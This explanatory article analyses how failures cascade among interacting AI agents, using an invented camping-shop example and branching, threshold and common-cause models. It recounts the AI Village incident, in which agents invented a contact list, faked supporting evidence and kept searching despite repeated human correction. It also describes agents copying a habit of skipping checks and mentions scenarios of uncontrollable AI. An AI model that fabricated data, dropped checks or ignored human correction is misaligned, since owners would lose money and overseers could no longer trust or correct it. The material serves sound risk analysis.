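# Cascading failures among interacting AI systems

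## How one AI system's failure becomes many

A cascading failure, or cascade, is a chain in which the failure of one system causes or worsens failures in others. In a power grid, for example, when one substation fails, its load moves to its neighbours, which also fail if they cannot carry it. But the New York Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, points out that where operators can rebalance the load, the same links spread the stress thinly and stop the cascade. Both outcomes are now possible among AI systems, because companies have begun to run many of them side by side and let them act on each other's output.

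### Agents and the links between them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which takes in text and produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes the loop that makes such a model an agent, in which it plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions, such as sending an email, running a program or placing an order, and feeds the results back as text. By this description, a chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent. The term is loosely defined, and the European Commission notes that it has no legal definition in the EU.

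A link is any channel through which one agent can affect another. It might be a message, a shared file or a price.

AI agents are most closely linked when they work in a team under one owner. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a lead agent can hand parts of a job to several teammates that work in parallel, as the software engineer Addy Osmani describes in *Claude Code Swarms* (2026). Outside programming, such teams were still rare in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that organisations had several agents but mostly had not connected them on purpose. The agents could still interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

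Links between firms are newer. In June 2026, Mastercard launched a service that lets agents transact with each other (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other*, 2026). By October, a group including Meta, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart was developing an open standard for how personal agents deal with businesses (PYMNTS, *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses*, 2026).

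Agents can also be linked without any agreement. They read the same websites, install the same code and watch the same prices, so an agent that publishes a tool or cuts a price can affect agents whose owners have never heard of it. Hugging Face, the model-sharing site that OpenAI agents attacked in 2026, is one of these shared resources. Agents increasingly create such resources themselves. MCP servers, for example, are programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute showing that the share of these servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

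Who can repair a link between AI systems depends on the kind of link. An owner can change how the systems in its own team connect, and firms can bind each other by contract or by the rules of a shared platform. On the open web, nobody has the authority to do either.

### Three routes that run from agent to agent

Failure can spread among AI systems, or appear in many of them at once, by four routes. An invented online shop for camping gear is enough to follow all four. An ordering agent buys the stock, a pricing agent sets the shop's prices, and a payments agent pays suppliers and refunds customers. They share a stock table, a work log and one account with the company that supplies their AI model. (The setting is not far-fetched. Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has argued that purchasing between businesses may suit AI agents because explicit rules tend to govern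 it, as PYMNTS reported in *Why the Fed Thinks B2B Payments Are Already Built for Agentic* (2026).)

A failure spreads most simply when one agent produces a wrong output and the next accepts it as input. For example, a shop's ordering agent might misread 120 tents as 1,200 in a sales report and order ten times too many. The pricing agent then finds 1,200 tents in the stock table and halves the price to clear them. The payments agent finds a valid order and pays the supplier's deposit, which empties the shop's bank account. The pricing and payments agents both did their jobs properly using a false number, so testing either one alone would reveal no fault.

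In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) give a similar hypothetical example, set in a factory. A forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units as 105K, and the procurement, production and logistics agents then commit millions to goods that nobody wants. A human colleague might have questioned the figure, but according to the report, language-model agents typically accept what another agent tells them and build on it. The problem is worse when the system is designed to let agents pass free-form text, in which a wrong statement can look correct, and when nobody is assigned to compare the final result with the original task.

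AI agents can pass on behaviour as well as data. Suppose that on a busy day the payments agent pays an invoice without matching it to a delivery note, and records the payment in the work log. The ordering agent uses the log as a guide to how the shop works, and starts placing orders without a stock count. The pricing agent then sees in the log that two agents are skipping checks, and stops checking that each price covers the cost. Every entry in the log is true, but the agents have picked up a habit of skipping checks from it. The habit gets stronger as it spreads, because each agent that adopts it adds another example for the rest. Training contributes to this, because it tends to make language models overly agreeable with their users, and the same tendency draws agents towards whatever the others already agree on.

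A case from mid-2025 involved both accepted errors and copied behaviour. It happened in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. Four agents were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Agents that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for four days, although humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. Reid and colleagues, who recount the episode, observe that the error spread even though the group included models from different companies.

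Agents can also make each other fail without exchanging anything, by exhausting a shared resource. The shop's account with its model supplier allows a fixed number of calls a day. On the first warm Saturday of spring, the pricing agent recalculates the whole catalogue every few minutes and uses up the allowance by eleven in the morning. The ordering agent then cannot reorder stoves and the payments agent cannot issue refunds, although both had made very few calls. The pricing agent broke no rule, since nobody had told it to limit its calls. Reid and colleagues describe the same problem with a pool of credits that resets daily, and class it as a tragedy of the commons, in which each user gains by taking more and everyone suffers the shortage. If agents manage how much is drawn from a reservoir or a power line, the water or capacity can run out in the same way.

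### A shared flaw, which is not a chain

All three agents in the shop run on the same model. One night the supplier installs a new version that ignores the decimal comma, so it reads 12,50 as 1250. In the morning the ordering agent reads 2,5 metres of rope as 25 and buys ten times too much. The pricing agent misreads a lamp's wholesale cost of 12,50 euros and lists the lamp at 2000 euros. The payments agent pays 1250 euros on a bill for 12,50.

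To the shop's owner this would look much like the morning of the tents, with three agents failing within hours, but here nothing passed between them. Each would have failed even if the other two had been switched off. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: several systems fail together because of one shared flaw or event. It is especially likely in a monoculture, where many systems rely on the same model, data or supplier. Reid and colleagues, in the 2025 report, distinguish it from copied behaviour because copying happens while agents influence each other, whereas the weakness of a monoculture is in the system's specification before the agents interact. Because no failure sets off another, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes, which is central to many formal models of cascades, is zero.

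The remedies differ accordingly. Reid and colleagues list controls for multi-agent failures, among them these:

| Route | Controls |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong output accepted as input | Fixed fields instead of free text at each handover; a check of the final result against the original task; a way to roll back |
| Behaviour copied from peers | First answers that agents give before reading each other's; one agent with the job of dissenting; shorter shared histories |
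| Shared resource exhausted | Quotas, prices or rationing that the platform enforces; automatic throttling when total use runs high |
| Shared flaw | Different models and prompts, above all for any model that checks the others |

Rolling back might have undone some of the damage from the decimal comma, but little else in the first three rows would have helped. Fixed fields don't help when every agent misreads the field on its own. A fourth agent that double-checked payments with the same model would also have read 12,50 as 1250 and approved the transfer. The shop needed a checker with a different weakness (another model, a plain calculator, or a person), or a supplier that tried the new version on one agent first.

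Running several different models is less convenient for a firm than maintaining one, and the 2025 report treats the single-model system as the status quo. Models from different companies are also less independent than the number of brand names suggests, because the companies train similar designs on overlapping text with similar methods. The AI Village shows that using different models does little to stop an error once it has started to spread.

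### Tight coupling and interactive complexity

A small fault that is a nuisance in one set of systems can be a disaster in another. The sociologist Charles Perrow attributed much of the difference to two properties, which the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* summarises.

Two parts of a system are tightly coupled when the link between them is so fast or so rigid that a fault passes from one to the other before anyone can step in. The camping shop's system is tightly coupled if the payments agent pays a deposit seconds after an order, and much less so if orders wait overnight for approval.

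A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. The shop has it because agents with separate jobs share one allowance, and nobody who set up the pricing agent considered refunds.

A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. A dam is tightly coupled because the failure of one part makes others fail, but engineers can easily understand what went wrong. A university is complex but loosely coupled because someone can fill in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a mistaken decision. Perrow worried about systems with both properties, such as nuclear plants, in which small failures combine in ways that confuse the operators and then spread too quickly to contain.

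AI agents can become tightly coupled without anyone choosing it. They act at machine speed, so a fault can pass through several of them before a person has read the first alert, and shared files can connect them in ways no designer planned. An owner can loosen the coupling by adding delays and approvals, but each one reduces the speed that made agents attractive.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

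In finance, systemic risk is the risk that an entire connected system breaks down, rather than just one of its members. Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, found several versions of the idea in use. In one, bank A defaults on bank B, the loss exceeds B's capital, and B defaults on C. Another is a common shock, where losses at one bank lead investors to pull their money from every bank with similar holdings. They call this "correlation without direct causation". It resembles the shared flaw in the camping shop, except that frightened investors spread some of the damage from bank to bank.

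They judged common shocks to be more frequent than dominoes, at least in the short term. Their best example is Continental Illinois, which failed in 1984 when nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. Congressional staff calculated that a 60 percent loss, more than ten times the actual loss, would have made only 27 of those banks insolvent. The rest had enough capital to absorb the loss without passing it on. This evidence predates the crisis of 2007–2009, in which distress at large firms was central, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2023), so it does not settle how dangerous dominoes are. It does show that having many links is not enough to cause a cascade if the members can absorb their losses.

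The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" differently. Under Article 3, it is a risk specific to general-purpose AI models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. A leading model that helped people build weapons could plausibly qualify even if no other system failed, while a cascade through hundreds of agents running on an old, weak model probably would not, even if it ruined many firms. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act has made the term a flexible but uncertain legal category.

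From here on, "systemic risk" has its financial meaning: the risk that a whole set of connected systems fails, either because one failure sets off others or because all the systems share a flaw.

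## How failure within a set of AI systems differs from danger caused by rivalry

No rivalry was involved when the camping shop's agents emptied its bank account. Many of the best-known warnings about AI, however, are about rivalry, such as laboratories skipping safety work to release a product first, or armies handing decisions to machines because the enemy might do it first. These two kinds of danger have different causes and mostly need different remedies, so they need separate names.

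Internal systemic risk comes from how the systems depend on and affect each other, and would remain even if their owners had no conflict. Rivalry-driven risk arises because developers, states, or agents acting for them compete or fight.

To distinguish danger caused by rivalry from failure within the set of AI systems, suppose all the owners shared one goal and trusted each other completely. They would stop anything they were doing only to beat one another, but would otherwise leave their systems and the links between them unchanged. Any danger that would then disappear comes from rivalry, and the rest is internal to the set.

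The owners in this story become friendlier but no better informed, so one of them may still not know that two agents share a spending limit. If a firm rushed out a faulty agent last year to beat a competitor, the fault remains, and from then on it is an internal risk. Criminals outside the group are also as hostile as before, although how far their attack spreads between systems is an internal matter.

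### Where other accounts draw the line

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) comes closest to making this distinction. It sorts the risks into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. AI races cover harm from competitive pressure, while organisational risks cover accidents that come from the complexity of AI and of the organisations that build it.

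"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" cites two accidents to show that catastrophe does not require a race. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, when the space race had largely faded. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk after poor maintenance and a procedural failure, killing at least 66 people. Challenger is the better example, because the Soviet Union would have had little use for a military anthrax laboratory if it had been on good terms with every other country, so rivalry was at least partly behind the leak. Both accidents were failures of a single organisation, so they do not show how failure spreads between systems.

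Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, sort risks by what change would have prevented the harm. Changing a malicious person's motives or access would have prevented misuse, and a more patient, competent or cautious engineer would have prevented an accident. They add structural risk, where changing any one person's behaviour would leave the danger about the same, because the situation would push anyone in it to act in much the same way. One of their examples is the European railways before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent but disputed reading, this helped to bring about a war that came largely from defensive decisions.

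Their question resembles the test above, but it changes one actor, whereas the test changes all the owners at once. Structural risk therefore includes both kinds of danger. If two nuclear powers each fear losing the ability to strike back, mutual trust would remove the danger. By contrast, Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes a highly optimised supply chain that a minor disruption can bring down. That chain would be no less fragile if all its firms trusted each other.

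Andrew Critch's work on harm from many interacting systems mixes failure and rivalry in a similar way. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes a hypothetical case in which one group deploys a powerful AI system that lacks a key ability. Another group publishes an algorithm, which the system picks up, becoming an unstoppable AI that neither group set out to build. Trust alone would not prevent this if the groups did not know about each other's work, but a shared goal would prevent it if they knew and carried on because stopping would have cost them money.

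*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that continue regardless of which agents carry out the steps, much as a group walking to a restaurant still gets there if one member wanders off. Several of Critch's examples involve rivalry. In the "Production Web", companies automate everything because those that don't will fall behind, and the machine-run economy eventually uses up what humans need to live. In "Flash War", two countries set their defences to retaliate automatically, and a malfunction in one system starts a war. If the countries trusted each other, the system would still malfunction, but there would be no war. Critch also suggests that building tightly coupled systems is a process of this kind, because people often patch the problems of one tight link by adding another, which could happen without any rivalry.

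*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures by the agents' goals rather than their owners'. Miscoordination is when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. Conflict is when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, including any outcome that could have been better for one agent without being worse for another. Collusion is when agents cooperate where they should compete, as in a market.

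Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, in a driving simulation. One had been trained to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the US, and the other by moving left, as in India. Although both had the goal of letting an ambulance through, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experiment was small and the models are now old. The researchers expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating, except where there is no time to communicate. They warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as AI improves, because those problems come from the systems' goals.

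The test does not work for collusion. Sellers who share one goal and trust each other completely are a cartel. They harm their customers, and more rivalry between them would help.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, which they describe as largely independent of the agents' precise incentives. The test mostly supports this:

| Risk factor | Meaning | If the owners shared a goal and trusted each other |
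| --- | --- | --- |
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | Less deception, but agents short of time could still fail to share what they know |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their links alters how the whole group behaves | Little change |
| Selection pressures | Training, or the choices of people who deploy agents, favour bad behaviour | Less reward for ruthlessness, but bad habits learned from human data would stay |
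| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other create feedback loops | Fewer loops between competitors, but others would stay |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or bind themselves to bad ones | Few threats, but mistaken commitments would stay |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | Little change |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents offer new ways to attack | Outsiders could still attack |

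### Five cases

The clearest example of rivalry is a race between laboratories that comes at the expense of safety. Critch and Krueger describe two teams that may both know how hard it is to make their systems safe, but are still tempted to move resources away from safety for fear that the other team will finish first. If the teams shared a goal, it would not matter which finished first, so neither would gain by rushing.

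A price war between bots is mostly rivalry too. Suppose the camping shop and a competitor each tell a pricing bot to stay one euro below the other, and by morning a 200-euro tent costs 3 euros. If the two shops merged, somebody would withdraw the instruction. Customers often benefit from a price war, so the danger is only that the bots cut prices too far. But if a single owner sold the tent on two websites, with a bot on each that undercut the lowest price online, the bots would drive the price down in the same way. Whoever set them up forgot to include a minimum price, and goodwill between owners would not fix that, because there is only one owner.

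A shared bug is an internal risk. The update that misread decimal commas would have done the same damage without any competitors. Trust between owners could make such bugs worse, since owners who cooperate on everything may well choose the same model. They may also be slow to notice a bug because, as Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out, a mistake that all the agents share looks like agreement to a human supervisor.

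A set of AI systems can also fail because errors build up as information passes along a chain, even when nobody gains from those errors. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested how well the model could use the new version to answer ten factual questions about the original. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

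The fifth case is an internal failure that resembles rivalry. The camping shop's owner tells the pricing agent to sell all the tents by the end of the month, and tells the ordering agent to keep at least a hundred in stock. The pricing agent cuts the price, the tents sell, the ordering agent buys more, and the shop loses money on every tent. If each agent can change the other's settings, they may start to override each other's changes (Anthropic has run an experiment on agents with incompatible tasks). Hammond and colleagues' definition would class this as a conflict, because the agents have different goals. But both agents belong to one owner, who has no other party to negotiate with, so the risk is internal. Single ownership is common enough that the Gradient Institute's 2025 report, by Reid and colleagues, deals with multi-agent systems under one organisation's control.

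### How rivalry makes internal failures more likely

Rivalry can also create internal risk, most obviously through haste. Critch and Krueger note that hurried developers find it harder to put security measures in place, which makes an accidental or unauthorised release more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a company that cuts spending on information security to keep up in a race, then loses control of one of its AI systems in a leak.

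Haste also tightens the coupling between systems. If a competitor's agents answer in seconds, a firm whose agents wait for human approval will be tempted to drop the approval. Armies face the same temptation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the US would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

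Competition can also reduce testing and safeguards. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

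Tests of how systems interact are especially easy to skip. Hammond and colleagues observe that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation. A firm with ten agents has 45 pairs to test, plus groups of three or more, and if it is short of time it will probably test each agent only on its own.

Rivals also have a reason to keep quiet about faults. Hammond and colleagues call information "a strategic asset" that selfish actors protect. They are writing about bargaining and markets, but the same incentive applies to bugs. If the camping shop discovers the decimal comma problem at eight in the morning, a warning could save the model supplier's other customers a lot of money, but some of those customers compete with the shop. This argument rests only on incentives, so the evidence is weaker than in the Uber case, where investigators established what the engineers had done.

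### Why the remedies differ

A single developer cannot end a race by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a developer who slows down to be careful gives less scrupulous developers an advantage. The remedies they propose for races therefore apply to all developers at once, through regulation, international coordination or public control.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recently proposed a plan of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with employee-level access, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limit, a laboratory would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

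A rule like this weakens the reason to hurry, because competitors have to wait too. The evaluators could matter as much as the limit, since a laboratory is more likely to wait if it can believe the others are waiting. Anthropic has also acted alone, delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to work on security, according to a TechCrunch story that Slashdot reposted as *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). The delay may make Anthropic's model safer, but it does not slow its competitors.

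None of this would have helped the camping shop much. A slower race might have given the supplier more time to test its update, but the shop would still have run three agents on one model with no pause before payments. The remedies for internal risk are isolation (cutting or narrowing links so that a fault cannot spread), a diversity of models, and slack (spare money, capacity or time to absorb a failure). An owner can usually arrange these for its own systems without anyone else's agreement, but they do little about a race, since a laboratory with perfectly isolated agents can still skip its safety tests.

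A remedy for one danger can also worsen the other. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that nations might avoid an arms race by developing advanced AI in a single joint project, like the particle physics laboratory CERN. If this worked, it would end the race, but much of the world might depend on one family of models with the same flaws. Keeping several independent developers avoids that dependence but leaves them free to compete.

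### Whether the two can be separated in practice

Real failures seldom have just one cause. The Uber crash, for example, could go in either category. Critch says his Flash War story is both an accident and the result of a harmful process, and that the two labels do not exclude each other. Similarly, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* says that a category of risks in which structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries.

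A deeper version of this objection is that many AI agents, and the shortcuts in them, would not exist without rivalry. Hammond and colleagues expect agents to spread because they give their users a competitive advantage. A world of trusting owners might therefore be so different from ours that we could learn little from it about our own risks.

I don't think this defeats the test, which is why it starts tomorrow, with the systems that already exist.

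Rivalry may explain why a flaw exists, but a peace agreement does not remove the flaw. The test also applies to individual causes, so nobody has to assign a whole event to one category. Chin similarly describes each risk on seven dimensions, such as whether it is intentional and whether it involves one agent or several. On this view, the Uber crash had both a rivalry-driven cause (the fear of looking bad) and a technical one (a brake that engineers expected to be over-sensitive). Fixing either might have prevented the crash.

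The objection does hold against any attempt to say what share of the danger comes from rivalry. When a disaster needs two causes, removing either one prevents all of it, so you could attribute 100% of the danger to each. In Flash War, either a detector that never malfunctioned or a lasting peace between the two countries would prevent the catastrophe.

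## Mathematical models of how failures spread

Engineers, sociologists and economists developed models of spreading failure to explain blackouts, fads and bank collapses long before AI agents existed. Most of these models leave out rivalry, which makes them suitable for studying internal systemic risk. They also show that a small change can turn a set of systems that absorbs its faults into one that multiplies them.

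### Branching

In the simplest model, a branching process, each system feeds its output to k others, and its failure makes each of those fail with probability q. The average number of failures that one failure directly causes, called the branching ratio, is R = kq. The model assumes that all the systems are alike, that each link passes on failure independently of the rest, and that there are always more working systems for failures to reach.

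Suppose each agent feeds four others and q is 0.20, so that R is 0.8. One failure causes 0.8 further failures on average, those cause 0.64 more, then 0.512, and so on. Including the first failure, the average total is 1/(1−R), or 5 failures. If q rises to 0.24 on every link, R becomes 0.96 and the average cascade grows to 25 failures, five times as many.

At q = 0.30, R is 1.2 and the series has no finite sum, but some cascades still die out by chance. The first failure has a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of bringing down none of its four neighbours. A cascade dies out only if each of the four possible branches either never starts or eventually dies out. If s is the probability that a cascade dies out, then s = (0.7 + 0.3s)⁴, which gives s ≈ 0.60. The other 40% of cascades grow without limit, or in practice until they run out of systems.

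Individual cascades vary widely in size around the average. With q at 0.24, a third of faults stop at the first system, but the standard deviation of cascade size is about 107 failures, more than four times the mean. An owner who has seen a few faults stop early has therefore learned little about R. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) describes how the distribution of cascade sizes changes around R = 1. At exactly 1, sizes follow a power law, in which large cascades are rarer than small ones but still common enough to matter. Above 1, cascades split into two groups, one small and one very large.

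Engineers who study blackouts have extended the model to allow for different types of system. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) replaces R with a table of averages, one for each pair of types. Whether cascades die out depends on the table's largest eigenvalue, which takes the place of R. For example, suppose a failed ordering agent brings down an average of 0.5 other ordering agents and 0.6 payments agents, and a failed payments agent brings down an average of 0.5 other payments agents and 0.6 ordering agents. Testing either type alone would give a branching ratio of 0.5, but the ratio for the two types together is 1.1.

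*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) applies branching to AI agents that create helper agents, which create helpers of their own. It counts only the helpers that receive authority to do something irreversible, such as deploying code, because a helper confined to a sealed test environment cannot cause the harm in question. An agent could launch 20 helpers and still have a branching ratio of 0.8 if only 4% of them got that authority.

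Suppose each agent with authority has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and can pass its authority to up to four helpers, each with the same probability. Wang's formulas then give roughly these chances that a catastrophe happens somewhere in the tree:

| Branching ratio of authority | Chance of a catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 5 in a million |
| 1.0 | 1,600 in a million |
| 1.2 | 400,000 in a million |

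In the last row, making each agent ten times safer would hardly change the result. The tree has a 40% chance of growing forever, and in an endless tree even a very unlikely failure eventually happens. Real trees are finite, so the 40% figure applies only to the idealised model, as Wang acknowledges. But the advice to limit how authority multiplies, rather than the number of helpers, doesn't depend on the tree being endless.

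Whether an error spreads also depends on which agents are connected. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models teams of language-model agents in which each agent picks up an error from its neighbours at one rate and drops it at another. While few agents hold the error, it spreads if the adoption rate multiplied by the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix exceeds the correction rate. That eigenvalue is 4 for five agents that all talk to each other, and about 1.7 for five agents in a line who talk only to their neighbours. With invented rates of 0.1 for adoption and 0.3 for correction, an error would grow in the first team (0.4 against 0.3) and fade in the second (0.17 against 0.3). The fitted model reproduced the pattern observed in the teams, where errors saturated quickly if agents were highly connected or communicated through a hub, and built up more slowly if communication was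 decentralised.

### Thresholds

In the branching model, a failed neighbour is equally likely to make a system fail no matter how many healthy neighbours the system has. That is wrong for any system that compares its inputs. For example, a pricing agent that watches ten competing shops might ignore a price cut at one shop but match it if three shops made it.

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) gives each member of a network a threshold, which is the fraction of its neighbours that must fail before it fails too. With a threshold of 0.2, a member with five neighbours fails after one of them does, while a member with six fails only after two do. Watts calls a member vulnerable if one failed neighbour is enough to make it fail. When a single fault occurs in a large, sparse network, almost no member has two failed neighbours at first, so the failure can only spread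 through vulnerable members. A very large cascade therefore needs a cluster of vulnerable members that extends across much of the network.

Watts's cascade condition states when such a cluster exists:

Σ k(k−1) ρₖ pₖ > z

Here pₖ is the share of members with k neighbours, ρₖ is the fraction of those members that are vulnerable, and z is the average number of neighbours. The factor k is included because a member with many links is more likely to be at the end of any given link, and the factor k−1 because a failure that arrives by one link can spread through the others. Dividing the left side by z gives a branching ratio for vulnerable members, and *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) expresses the condition this way, as a reproduction number above 1.

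If links are random and every threshold is 0.2, Watts's condition gives these values:

| Average number of neighbours | Branching ratio among vulnerable members |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

Large cascades are possible only when the average number of neighbours per member is between just over 1 and about 5.8. Below that range, the network has too few links for a failure to spread far. Above it, most members have so many neighbours that one failure has little effect on them. The condition doesn't give the probability of a large cascade or its size.

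Watts found cascades of many sizes near the sparse end of this window. Near the dense end, nearly every fault dies out, but an occasional one that looked the same at the start spreads to most of the network. Watts also found that more varied thresholds make a network more vulnerable. By that logic, replacing identical agents with a mixture could make a cascade easier to start, because some of the new agents may fail easily, even though the mixture protects against a shared flaw.

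*Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2008) applied the same mathematics to banks. It simulated 1,000 banks, each with 20% of its assets in loans to other banks and a capital buffer of 4% of its assets. A bank that has lent equally to four others loses 5% of its assets when one of them defaults, so it fails. A bank that has lent equally to ten others loses 2% for each default, so it survives one but would fail after three.

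Gai and Kapadia simulated the loss of one random bank's outside assets, drawing 1,000 networks for each average number of links per bank. They counted a run as contagion if more than 5% of the banks failed. Contagion was most frequent, at about 80% of runs, when banks had three to four links on average. Above eight links, it occurred in at most five of the 1,000 runs at each average, but all the banks failed every time it did. The extra links spread losses more thinly, but they also meant that once several banks had failed, the survivors had usually lent to more than one of them.

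Five total collapses in 1,000 runs raise the average number of failed banks per run by only five. That equals the average cascade size in the branching example with R at 0.8, where a typical cascade involves a handful of failures and total collapse is practically impossible. A regulator who looked only at averages could not distinguish the two cases. In the version of their paper that the Bank of England published after the financial crisis, Gai and Kapadia (2010) explained why the financial system's resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 should not have reassured anyone.

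The simulated banks were all the same size, with randomly placed links, whereas real banking networks have highly connected hubs. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) reviews simulations of networks with hubs. These networks withstand the failure of a random bank better than networks without hubs, but they are more fragile if a hub fails.

How much of this applies to AI depends on whether agents compare their inputs. Extra links protect a bank by making each loan smaller, but they protect an agent only if it weighs one source against another. Language-model agents typically accept what another agent tells them, according to Reid and colleagues. If one bad message is enough to mislead an agent however many good ones it receives, every agent is vulnerable, so densely connected networks are no longer safe and adding links only increases the risk.

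### Common causes

When a shared flaw makes several systems fail at once, R is zero and neither model can describe the failure. Reliability engineers handle this case with the beta-factor model, which they use for backup equipment, such as three pumps where one would be enough.

Each unit fails with probability p. A fraction β of that probability comes from causes that hit every unit together, and the rest comes from causes that hit each unit separately. The chance that all n units fail is then about

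βp + ((1−β)p)ⁿ

If each of three units fails with probability p = 0.01, and a fraction β = 0.1 of that probability comes from a shared cause that disables all three, the shared cause contributes 0.001 to the probability of total failure. Separate failures contribute 0.009 cubed, or less than one in a million, so the total is about 0.001. If the three units were fully independent, it would be 0.000001, so a modest shared component makes total failure about a thousand times more likely.

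Adding units beyond the second barely helps. Going from two to three lowers the chance of total failure from 0.00108 to 0.00100, and a hundred units would still leave it at 0.001. Cutting β to 0.01 would lower that to 0.0001. The camping shop's extra agent, which would have double-checked payments with the same model, is close to the worst case. If 90% of the failure probability is shared, two agents both fail with probability of about 0.009, compared with 0.01 for one agent, so the shop would pay for twice as many model calls to reduce the chance of failure by only about 10%.

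The model is crude because it assumes a shared cause disables either every unit or none, so it can't represent a flaw that affects two AI models out of three. Engineers also have to estimate β from failure records, which are available for pumps but scarce for AI agents. Experimenters can at least measure how often different AI models err on the same cases. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, expects bad behaviour to correlate strongly among copies of one model, because something in a shared environment could trigger it in all of them. Anderson therefore prefers monitors from a different model family.

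Shared flaws and chains can also occur together. Wang adds the possibility that all agents in the tree share a defect that always leads to catastrophe. If the chance of such a defect is one in 10,000, the total risk in the table's first row rises from 5 to about 105 in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the defect, and limiting branching would not remove that part.

### When each firm's caution endangers both

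Firms can create a common cause of failure when each tries to reduce its own risk. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale et al., 2011) analyses banks that each spread their money over several assets to protect themselves. If they all spread it in the same way, they hold the same assets and are more likely to fail together.

An example with two firms and two assets shows the conflict. Suppose that in a given year each asset has an 8% chance of losing 30% of its value and a 2% chance of losing 70%, independently of the other. A firm fails if it loses more than 20% of its money. A firm with everything in one asset has a 10% chance of failing, because either loss is enough. A firm that splits its money evenly survives a 30% loss on one asset, because it loses only 15% of its money. It fails if either asset loses 70% or both lose 30%, which has a 4.6% chance of happening.

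| | Each firm holds a different asset | Both firms split evenly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A particular firm fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| Exactly one firm fails | 18% | 0% |
| Both firms fail | 1% | 4.6% |

Splitting cuts each firm's own risk by more than half, so each will want to do it. But it also makes it more than four times as likely that both firms will fail, because they now have identical holdings and always fail together.

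Which arrangement is better overall depends on how bad a double failure is. If it is only twice as bad as a single one, both firms should split, since that produces fewer failures in total. Splitting is the worse choice when a double failure is more than five times as bad as a single one, which could happen if each firm were the other's only backup.

The same reasoning applies if the assets are two AI models. A firm that gives half its work to each is less exposed to a fault in either, but if its competitors do the same, a serious fault in one model affects them all. This risk comes from within the group, since no firm is trying to beat another. An inspector who checked each firm separately would approve them all and miss the shared risk.

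### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

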